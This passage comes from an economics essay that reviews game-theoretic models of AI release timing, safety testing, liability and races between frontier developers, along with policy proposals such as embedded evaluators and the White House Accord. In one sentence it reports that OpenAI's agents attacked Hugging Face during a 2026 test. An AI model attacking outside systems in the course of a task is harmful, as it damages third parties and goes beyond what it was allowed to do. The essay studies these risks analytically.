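Now suppose a second developer has a similar model with the same risk. When both models are on sale, each developer serves half of the market, so it earns half the profit if its model is safe and pays half the liability if it isn't. If only one developer releases in the first period and its model proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, after the other arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this first-mover advantage. An early developer can improve its model with data from its users, and customers who have built their work around one assistant find it hard to switch.

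The two models may also share faults, since developers use similar methods. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the faults are unrelated, and 1 if the models are always both safe or both unsafe. The chance that both are safe is

(1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*).

In another example, tests are perfect (*β* = 1), the risk is 25%, *L* = 4, *δ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5. Without a rival, a developer would test first, because it would release at once only if the risk were below 20%. With two developers, there is a 65.6% chance that both models are safe, and each developer has a 9.4% chance of being the only one with a safe model.

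If both developers test first, each gets half of the second-period market when both models are safe and all of it when only its own is safe, so each expects to earn 0.656 × ½ + 0.094 × 1 = 0.422. If both rush, each expects to earn 0.656 × 1 + 0.094 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.297, which is 0.125 less than if both test.

The table shows what a developer expects to earn from each choice, depending on what its rival does.

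| Developer's choice | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Test first, *k* = 0.8 | 0.422 | 0.225 |
| Release now, *k* = 0.8 | 0.369 | 0.297 |
| Test first, *k* = 0.9 | 0.422 | 0.159 |
| Release now, *k* = 0.9 | 0.434 | 0.297 |

At *k* = 0.8, a developer earns more by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to test or to release immediately. Both testing and both releasing immediately are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its own decision alone. At *k* = 0.9, releasing immediately earns more whatever the rival does. Both developers do so and earn 0.297 each, although each would have earned 0.422 if both had tested.

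A developer that releases early and alone expects to lose 0.25 in the first period (0.75 in profit minus 1 in liability). The head start it gains is worth the chance that both models are safe multiplied by (*k* − ½), because the developers compete for customers later only if both are safe. At *k* = 0.8 this is 0.197, less than the expected loss. But if the rival is also releasing early, the two share the first-period market and each bears only half of the loss, 0.125, so a developer can gain by joining a rush it wouldn't start. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. In the example, it becomes possible when *k* exceeds 0.69, and rushing becomes the only equilibrium above 0.88.

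At *k* = 0.8, the race might stop if each developer were confident that the other would test, but at *k* = 0.9, a developer that knew its rival was testing would have a reason to release.

With *C* = 1 and *D* = 20 as before, the rush makes society worse off by 3.5 and the two developers together by only 0.25. Even developers who recognized that they were harming themselves would notice only a small part of the damage.

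A race is more likely when the two developers' models tend to share faults. If one developer's model is safe, its rival's is then probably safe too, so the two can expect to compete for customers, and a head start is worth more. At *k* = 0.9, both developers testing would still be an equilibrium if their faults were unrelated, but not once the correlation exceeds one third.

In this example, if liability *L* rises to 10, both developers test when the risk is 25%, however large the first-mover advantage. But they can still rush less risky models. At *k* = 0.8, competition can cause a rush when the risk is between 20 and 27% if *L* = 4, and between 9 and 13% if *L* = 10. So even the liability that gives a single developer the right incentives doesn't fully protect the public when there are two.

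These results depend heavily on *k*, and 0.8 and 0.9 are not measurements. If customers buy whichever model is better that month, *k* is close to one half, and a developer gains almost nothing by rushing. Choi and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the advantage from users' data may be weak when additional data soon stops improving a model much. To apply the analysis to a given release, we would need to know how many customers the first developer keeps once an equally good model is available. A bank that has spent a year connecting its systems to one model will probably stay longer than a student with a monthly subscription.

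Choi and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce the first-mover advantage by supporting open-weight models, which give customers cheap alternatives. This proposal conflicts with their assumption that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model, since nobody can recall published weights. They also think direct regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified because governments have few ways to change *k* or the similarity between models.

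### Waiting for the rival to go first

When tests are imperfect, a rival's release lets you learn about your own model's safety without releasing it. Suppose again that the risk is 25% and the correlation is 0.5. If the rival releases and nothing goes wrong, the chance that your own model is unsafe falls to 12.5%. If the rival's model causes a disaster, the chance rises to 62.5%. Passing a test that catches 80% of unsafe models would then bring it back to 25%. With *L* = 4, you would release after the rival's disaster only if your model passed a test that catches more than 85% of unsafe models.

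A developer may therefore wait, hoping its rival will take the risk first. Suppose the models are either both safe or both unsafe (*ρ* = 1), the risk is 28%, tests catch 75% of unsafe models, *L* = 4, *δ* = 1, and the first-mover advantage is small (*k* = 0.6). If only one developer releases now, it expects to earn 0.03, while the other learns from the result and earns 0.29. Each earns 0.16 if both release now and about 0.12 if both test.

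Each developer would prefer the other to release first, so both test. Together they earn 0.23, but they would have earned 0.32 if either or both had released early. Competition has made them slower than if they had planned the releases together, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

A wait that makes the developers worse off doesn't necessarily make society worse off. If *C* = 1 and the total harm is 8, a liability of 4 is exactly right, and society also loses from the wait. If the harm is 20, an early release would be far worse for society than the wait.

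The example also depends on each developer keeping its test results to itself, as Choi and colleagues assume. If the developers shared their results, an unsafe model would go undetected only when both tests missed it, or one time in 16. They would then earn 0.65 together without anyone releasing early. Sharing test results would benefit them much more than experimenting on the public.

A developer may also wait when the two models' faults are unrelated and it can learn nothing from its rival. It may do so if the first-mover advantage is small and the risk is high, because there is then a good chance that the rival's model will fail and leave the whole market to the developer that waited.

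Choi and colleagues find three regimes as the risk rises. They set *L* and *δ* to 1, so that a disaster costs the developer only one period's profit. Developers then tolerate high risks, and below 50% it is in their joint interest to release at once. With *k* = 0.8, the regimes above that are:

- From 50 to 62%, competition can cause a race to the bottom.
- From 62 to 73%, it can make developers wait too long.
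- Above 73%, developers would test first whether or not they coordinated, so competition makes no difference.

"Can" here means "for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation." The order makes sense because, as the risk rises, going first becomes more expensive and a rival's experiment becomes more valuable. The boundaries assume that when both waiting and rushing are equilibria, developers choose the one that earns them more. If they don't, races driven by the fear of missing out can happen in the middle range too. The percentages aren't predictions about AI. Developers facing higher liability would become cautious at much lower risks.

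### When withdrawal doesn't stop the harm

So far we have assumed that a disaster ends when the developer withdraws the model. This makes an early release look attractive, because the developer finds out for certain whether its model is safe, and any harm lasts only one period. If the harm instead continues at the same rate in the second period whatever the developer does, immediate release is justified only at lower levels of risk. In the first example, the risk below which a single developer releases at once falls from 24% to 12%, and the risk below which immediate release is best for society falls from 11% to 5%.

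A developer can't recall a model's weights once they are published, and it may also be unable to undo the effects of a paid service. For example, if pupils use a chatbot for two years and don't learn to write essays, their school can cancel its subscription in a day, but the pupils will still have missed two years of learning.

Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the best pace depends on whether people can reverse their use of AI and whether anyone can discover the harm without releasing it. In his analysis, society chooses what share of people will use an AI system in the first of two periods. If the system is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in that period equals the share of people using it, so releasing it to 20% of people gives a 20% chance of discovery.

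Suppose the benefit per period is 1, the harm is 4 if the system turns out to be harmful, and both periods count equally. If nobody could learn anything, society should use the system only when the risk of harm is below 25%. If people can learn by using it and can stop afterwards, a full release is worthwhile up to a risk of 40%, because society can drop a harmful system after one period. If they can't stop, a full release is best only up to 14%. Between 14% and about 29%, society should begin with a limited release. At a risk of 20%, for instance, about two thirds of people should get the system first. (The manuscript's printed thresholds contain slips in the algebra, so these figures come from its payoff equations.)

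*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman called the risks of AI real but said that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn." Gans gives some support to this view, pointing out that laboratory tests may miss harms that depend on how people change their behavior, such as students losing motivation. A new social media algorithm might also seem harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once millions are using it.

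The argument for early release as an experiment works only for harms that laboratory tests can't find and that people can stop after release. A developer can test whether its model helps people break into computers without releasing it. If laboratory tests are as informative as an early release, the release has no extra value as an experiment.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a short article for a general audience, Gans says that the consequences of AI will probably be hard to reverse. He recommends small experiments, rather than a pause in development, to reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

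Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude more cautiously that adoption should be gradual, and typically slow at first and faster later. In their analysis, society learns about the dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, so there is no need to release it in order to learn. They also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because each year's improvement also makes a possible disaster worse. Under these conditions, rapid progress is a reason for a slower release, contrary to Jensen Huang's view that it is a reason to go as fast as possible.

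Choi and colleagues also assume that tests harm nobody, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of doing its full damage while the developer is testing it. In the first example, the developer then gives up on the model at risks above 45%, instead of 56%. It also releases the model without testing at risks up to 26%, instead of 24%. Better containment would therefore prevent accidents during tests and make developers more willing to run them.

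### When the developer misjudges the risk

Liability can change a developer's decision only through the harm the developer expects. In the example with one developer, *L* = 10 was exactly right because both the developer and society knew the risk. Suppose instead that the developer believes the risk is 10%, but it is really 40%, and society would prefer that the model never be released. The developer releases it at once, even with *L* = 10.

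A court could try to correct this with much higher damages, but this developer would give up the model only if the liability exceeded 45. At that level, a second developer that correctly estimated its own risk at 20% would also give up its model, even though society would gain if it tested the model and released it after a pass. No single level of liability works for both developers, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which one is too optimistic.

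Guerreiro and colleagues study a general version of this problem, in which developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and regulators can't observe what developers believe. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would work if everyone had the same beliefs, but optimists expect to pay less than the rest of society thinks they will. A regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm and adjusted for the developer's optimism. This would work if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, but the tax is higher for optimists, so every developer has a reason to pretend to be more worried than it is.

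The proposed solution is a rule in two stages. The regulator first either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. If it requires a test, it then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the model widely or must withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the developer no longer makes the final decision. More than 50 financial regulators already use a similar approach, which began in Britain in 2015 and lets companies try new products on a few customers under supervision.

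Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, an example Guerreiro and colleagues give. But they argue that a developer left to itself will trial a model whose safety is uncertain on more people than society would want, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders and underestimates the rest.

The proposal relies on a regulator that judges the risk better than the company does. Guerreiro and colleagues assume this by using the regulator's beliefs to measure what is good for society. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will keep useful models off the market. Their analysis also includes only one developer, and the trial is useful only if that developer can reverse the release.

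*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), which studies the choice between research paths, is more favorable to liability. It finds that rules that apply after a harm, especially liability, often work better than restrictions beforehand. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because liability works well when developers understand the danger and can pay for the harm, while the case for a mandatory trial is strongest when a developer believes its model is safe and the regulator has good reason to disagree.

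### Models that improve while they wait

Choi and colleagues assume that a model can't be improved, so the company discards it if it fails the test. Real developers usually repair a model that fails. If the developer in the first example could always repair a fault by the second period, once a test or a disaster had revealed it, the risk below which it releases at once would rise only from 24% to 25%. But it would never give up on a model, however high the initial risk, because it could sell a repaired one later. Being able to repair models therefore makes testing worthwhile for very risky ones, but gives a developer little extra reason to test a moderately risky one.

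Waiting may also make the product more useful. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) finds that rivals release earlier than is best for society even when their models keep improving for as long as they work on them. It also finds that a mandatory delay can make things worse. If a fixed wait starts when a developer announces its model, rivals compete to announce early, and the model's quality is settled before the wait begins. Minimum quality standards avoid this problem because a developer can't meet them sooner by announcing an unfinished model. A regulator that imposes a delay should at least let the developer use the time to repair the model.

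It is not always best to do safety research before raising capability further. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that stronger models can make this research more productive, though people remain exposed to the earlier dangers until those models arrive.

Finally, a developer can release a model to some users before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) observes that existing safety frameworks cover only whether to deploy a model, not how long defenders should have it before attackers do. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies that interval together with liability. Depending on the circumstances, the best choice can be to withhold the model, give some users access first, or release it to everyone at once. A longer head start for defenders goes with the same or higher liability, because the stronger incentives from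 higher liability can take effect while attackers still lack access. But if wider access is valuable enough, a shorter head start and lower liability may be better.

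## When rival developers race and when they slow down together

Slowing development is a bigger sacrifice than delaying a release, but the heads of two frontier developers have said they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange between them at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Several economic models explain why such an agreement is hard, and when rivals would slow down without one.

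### A race in which each team decides once

The oldest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that nothing goes wrong, and if something does go wrong, everyone loses everything.

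In the model, the result depends on enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds the AI safely. At an enmity of 0, a team is equally happy whoever wins, and at 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability is 0.3 higher, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety below *s* − 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5, the follower values the leader's win at 0.5*s* and its own at no more than *s* − 0.3. It will let the leader win as long as *s* is at most 0.6. The leader can therefore afford a safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, it can afford only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. In general,

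winner's safety = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the top team's average lead over the second is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

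*Racing to the precipice* also reports the surprising result that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other. A likely reason is that a team that knows it is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. This may not justify secrecy in practice, because each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do. In the version of the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each firm's safety cuts encourage its competitors to cut too. In a real race that lasts for years, a firm could also respond to a competitor's restraint with restraint of its own.

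### A race for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of firms affects the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the industry's resources, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI is likely to arrive sooner and to be more dangerous.

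Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI becomes so dangerous that even the winner can expect to lose by developing it, but the firms still race. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 20, and the chance of disaster is 40%. Winning is then worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out loses 8 on average, while a firm that joins the race with an even chance of winning loses only 5. Both firms would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing if the other races.

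In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part in the race, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still invest billions in it. It would also explain why a firm might ask for industry-wide regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds its rivals reduces the pressure to keep up with them.

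Giving firms more resources, such as chips, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the critical number. The risk rises if there are more firms than that and falls if there are fewer, because they then spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A government that restricts chips when there are only a few firms could therefore make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. We don't know whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, so we can't use the model to tell whether restricting chips now would help.

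One firm can slow the others if it credibly commits to more safety work. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of finishing first. A firm that spends three extra months on safety then runs a 14% risk of losing the race in that time. If the rival binds itself to a slower schedule and its monthly chance falls to 2%, the same three months carry a 6% risk. The lower risk lets the firm do more safety work, which in turn makes it less risky for the rival to be cautious. But if the rival could drop its commitment at any time, the firm would have little reason to count on the lower risk.

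An earlier model by one of the same researchers, in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), gives a different answer about the number of firms. In this model, all players die if their unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Whether a given level of activity can last depends only on the most reckless player. More firms therefore do not always mean more risk, but in both models two competitors are more dangerous than one.

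*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds a "suicide region", where competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. It proposes using liability to slow them down. Damages can't deter a company from causing a disaster that nobody would survive to sue over, but the same alignment failure could also cause a smaller disaster, and a company that can't tell in advance which it will be has reason to avoid both.

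### When slowing down together is stable

On 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models the choice he described. In the model, two firms choose how fast to raise their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold marks the highest capability that safety research can currently handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g*. If *g* = 0.5, safety research needs two years to catch up with one year of full-speed development.

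There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the capability threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Only the more advanced firm's capability affects the risk, so the other firm can't reduce the risk by holding back.

A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability rises at full speed and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's does. If both race, their profits therefore grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace themselves by staying exactly on the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no hazard. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant at *λ*. Pacing pays both firms more if the hazard is larger than the growth they give up:

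*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If *g* = 0.5 and joint profits grow by 0.1 a year at full speed, the right side is 0.05. Racing then raises annual profit growth by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the firms if the hazard is no more than about 5% a year.

The firms compare only their own profits. At a hazard of 4% a year, both would rather race, even though that means a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

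Even when both firms would earn more by pacing, either may gain by racing alone. Let *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, so that joint growth is still 0.1, and let the hazard be 10% a year. The table shows a firm's expected earnings, in years of its present profit, with future profits discounted by 15% a year.

| Firm's choice | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | 3.3 |
| Race | 20 | 6.7 |

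Each firm earns 10 if both pace themselves and 6.7 if both race. But if its rival's speed were fixed, a firm would earn twice as much by racing as by pacing itself, whatever that speed was. This is the prisoner's dilemma that many people see in the AI industry.

Pacing becomes stable only if each firm watches the other and speeds up as soon as the other does. A firm that starts to race then gets 6.7 instead of 20, so it has no reason to start. The threat to speed up is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

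For the same reason, racing can continue even though both firms would prefer to pace. A firm that slows down against a rival that keeps racing loses ground, and the danger continues because the rival's model is above the threshold. Only a firm with a lead can make both firms safe by slowing down alone, and only until the rival catches up. It gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.15 a year, so it will do this if the hazard is above 15%. This gives three regions:

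| Hazard per year | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5 to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead tries pacing until its rival catches up. It earns 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This difference of under 2% is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would do better if they slowed down together.

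Whether firms would pause together also depends on how far capability already exceeds the threshold. If it is far above, a pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain risky until safety research catches up. With the numbers in the example, tied firms would pause together if catching up took less than about 3.2 years, and would rather race if it took longer. Firms that would both agree to pause today might therefore both refuse after a few more years of racing.

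Developers lose less by pacing when safety research is faster relative to the fastest possible development (*g*). If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries of the middle region fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. AI tools that double both speeds leave *g* unchanged.

### Progress that rivals can't see

The threat to speed up works only if a firm can tell that its rival has started to race. That is hard to tell when companies keep their strongest models unreleased, as Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly did in late 2026.

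Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to a case in which rivals see a firm's progress only when the firm deploys, after a fixed lag. A firm can then secretly break the agreement, build a lead and keep it after its rival begins to race. In the example, we can calculate the longest lag at which pacing remains stable.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
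| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Six months of hidden work is enough to undo pacing when pacing is only slightly better than racing, but a secret lead isn't worth the risk when the danger is great. These figures assume that a model isn't dangerous until its developer deploys it, which the accidents of 2026 contradict. If hidden work is dangerous, a firm has less to gain from it, but its rival may face that danger without knowing.

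An outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, as an example. The evaluator would have to tell rivals or the public how far the company has got. A confidential report to the company's board might improve its safety work but wouldn't reassure rivals.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. Information helps a firm punish a rival that speeds up, which discourages racing. If a firm could make only one choice, it would use the information only to judge how much safety it must give up to win.

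In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a more drastic choice, where each firm develops at full speed until it stops permanently. The hazard comes from developing AI rather than using it, so once both firms stop, they are safe and keep earning. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they will not go past a certain capability, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

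Racing forever can be stable between firms that trust each other to be rational only if each firm is very slow to notice that its rival has stopped. With the profits in the example above and a hazard of 35% a year, noticing would have to take more than about 5.6 years on average. Frontier developers watch each other closely enough to notice much sooner.

Mistrust makes stopping much harder. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Sensible firms can then end the race either by one stopping first and hoping the other follows when it finds out, or by both stopping on an agreed date. The sooner firms find out that a rival has stopped, the more attractive it is to stop first, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But it also becomes more tempting to break the agreement and keep going until there is proof that the other firm has stopped.

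In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the technology is extremely dangerous, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. If one unit of time is a year, an agreed date can work when news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, and stopping first works when it takes less than about seven months. In between, neither method works and the firms race until disaster. A little more transparency can therefore be worse than none, at least when trust is very low. This gap disappears when the firms trust each other more.

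### An estimate of how much competition speeds things up

To estimate the size of the effect, the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A disaster at any of them would destroy the value of all three. If they get through the period without a disaster, one wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning. A company a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

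If the companies race, they finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint value, they would take 69.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

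In the model, each company's computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months it is about 2,900 times what it was at the start. Even a 0.06% share, which looks like a complete halt, is then more than all the computing power the company started with.

The delay is valuable because safety research continues in the meantime, and its findings protect every later AI system. If companies learned nothing from safety research, slower development would only expose people to the danger for longer, and companies in the model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

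Gan separates the reasons for racing by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard for a company to accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, since the delay only postpones the profits. A company deciding on its own counts only the third of the hazard that falls on itself, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points. The chance to win the prize adds another 7.5 points. Racing companies therefore accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

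Gan attributes the gap between a 75% and a 6% chance of catastrophe to two causes. Companies compete for a prize, and each fails to count all the hazard it causes. The contest's share of the gap depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after making each company count all its hazard closes only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so either one alone adds much less danger than both together.

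One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one company cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three. So in Gan's model, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that commits to restraint can slow its rivals, but not nearly enough. Gan also finds that a small cut can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every survivor keeps.

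Gan also finds that perfect openness would slow the companies as much as a common rule. If each company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each finding would also advance all three companies at once, so each company would face the full hazard created by its own research. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the contest. Published findings also reach foreign rivals and criminals, who are not in the model.

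Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He assumed the 50% share, then chose how strongly the prize depends on speed so that the model would reproduce it. The comparison of 18 and 69 months is therefore not a forecast, and the model is not evidence that competition leads companies to spend half their computing power on capability. But if they do so under these conditions, the model implies that impatience and the hazard they ignore can't explain it.

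If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest explains only 44% of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes companies choose the assumed share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers put the risk at 5 to 10%, though they weren't asked about a race at full speed. Companies in the model also earn no income from customers during the takeoff, and a real company that needs this income might use less of its computing power for research.

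### The essay, the letter and the Accord

According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Introducing evaluators before trying to coordinate makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators make it harder to race in secret, so a later agreement is easier to keep. Coordination can then move the companies from racing to pacing if both are stable. But evaluators don't slow anyone by themselves. If the companies think the yearly risk to their own profits is below the lower boundary, evaluators will only confirm that everyone is racing.

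"Pacing the Frontier", the staff letter about competitive pressure, came out in July 2026, before the essay. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down alone. The models support that choice, because one company's slowdown removes only part of the danger and its rivals may keep the advantage they gain.

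On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so Nvidia could sign it without giving up Jensen Huang's view that companies should go as fast as they can.

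Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, since each company gains as much from speed as before. It could still reduce the danger if the audits lead to more safety work. In his model, raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% at every company lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing faster. They end up spending all their remaining computing power on capability and none on serving customers, which shows how much the model's results depend on leaving out income from customers. A reduction of 21 percentage points would still be well worth having, if audits could really make companies do five times as much safety work.

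The Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. If the results stay private, the audits can't show rivals that a company isn't racing, which is what Fudenberg and Koh want embedded evaluators to do.

Nothing since then suggests that the Accord has slowed development. OpenAI ended its September pause two days after signing and released a new flagship model in November. Late that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were both training new models. Two months is too short to judge the audits, and we can't know how fast the companies would have gone without the Accord. But they have not agreed on a common pace, which would make the most difference according to the race models.

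### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Some of the models support this worry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a market with fewer firms can be safer, and Gan's common rule is defined as the one that earns the companies the most in total, an arrangement economists would normally call a cartel. Gan doesn't count what customers lose by waiting four years longer for better AI, but he also doesn't count what people outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe.

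Whether a pacing rule protects the leaders depends on whom it restrains. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leading firm slows down while the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up. A cap on capability therefore helps smaller competitors, because it restrains only the developers that have reached it. A fixed cost for every developer, such as a licence fee or compulsory audits, puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

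The companies also need to coordinate without fixing prices. Gan thinks competition law can distinguish an agreement about the pace of research or safety standards from one about prices or output. American guidelines already weigh the benefits of joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. He doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless, and he cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which thinks even the regular meetings under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns. If an outside body set and published the limit, the companies would have less to discuss in private.

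### Whether a slowdown would help foreign rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the other objection in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as calling hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that in a close race, if the United States and China both understood the stakes, either would be tempted to break out of an agreement. On this view, American companies that slow down together are in the same position as one company that slows down alone.

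Gan's result for a single company suggests that this is partly right. If a foreign developer ignores the rule, much of the danger remains, and the companies that obey fall behind. Polborn's finding that the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last also supports this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gives more reason for hope, because its firms slow down when a rival credibly does. A foreign government might do the same, but it would need to believe that the Americans had really slowed down, and it might want more from AI than profit.

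A country with a lead can slow down for a while without losing it. In the example with *g* = 0.5, the leader develops at half speed and its rival at full speed, so a one-year lead lasts two years and a three-month lead lasts six months. The risk remains zero during this period if the leader's models stay at or below the safety threshold, because the rival's models are weaker still. The leader can use the time to negotiate an agreement and develop ways to check compliance.

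Once the rival has caught up, the leader needs some way to enforce an agreement. It can threaten to race again. Fudenberg and Koh, who think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, mention proposals under which each country could respond to a breach by sabotaging or destroying the other's data centers. That threat might deter a breach, but a country that misread its rival's progress could start a conflict over a violation that never happened.

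*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* supports Aschenbrenner's view of the end of the race. It finds that rivals' verification of each other's research slows the race during development but destabilizes the final stage, when one side may be able to break out and gain a decisive advantage. A country that has used up its lead by then would have to rely entirely on verification when it works least well.

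## What competition has done to safety work so far

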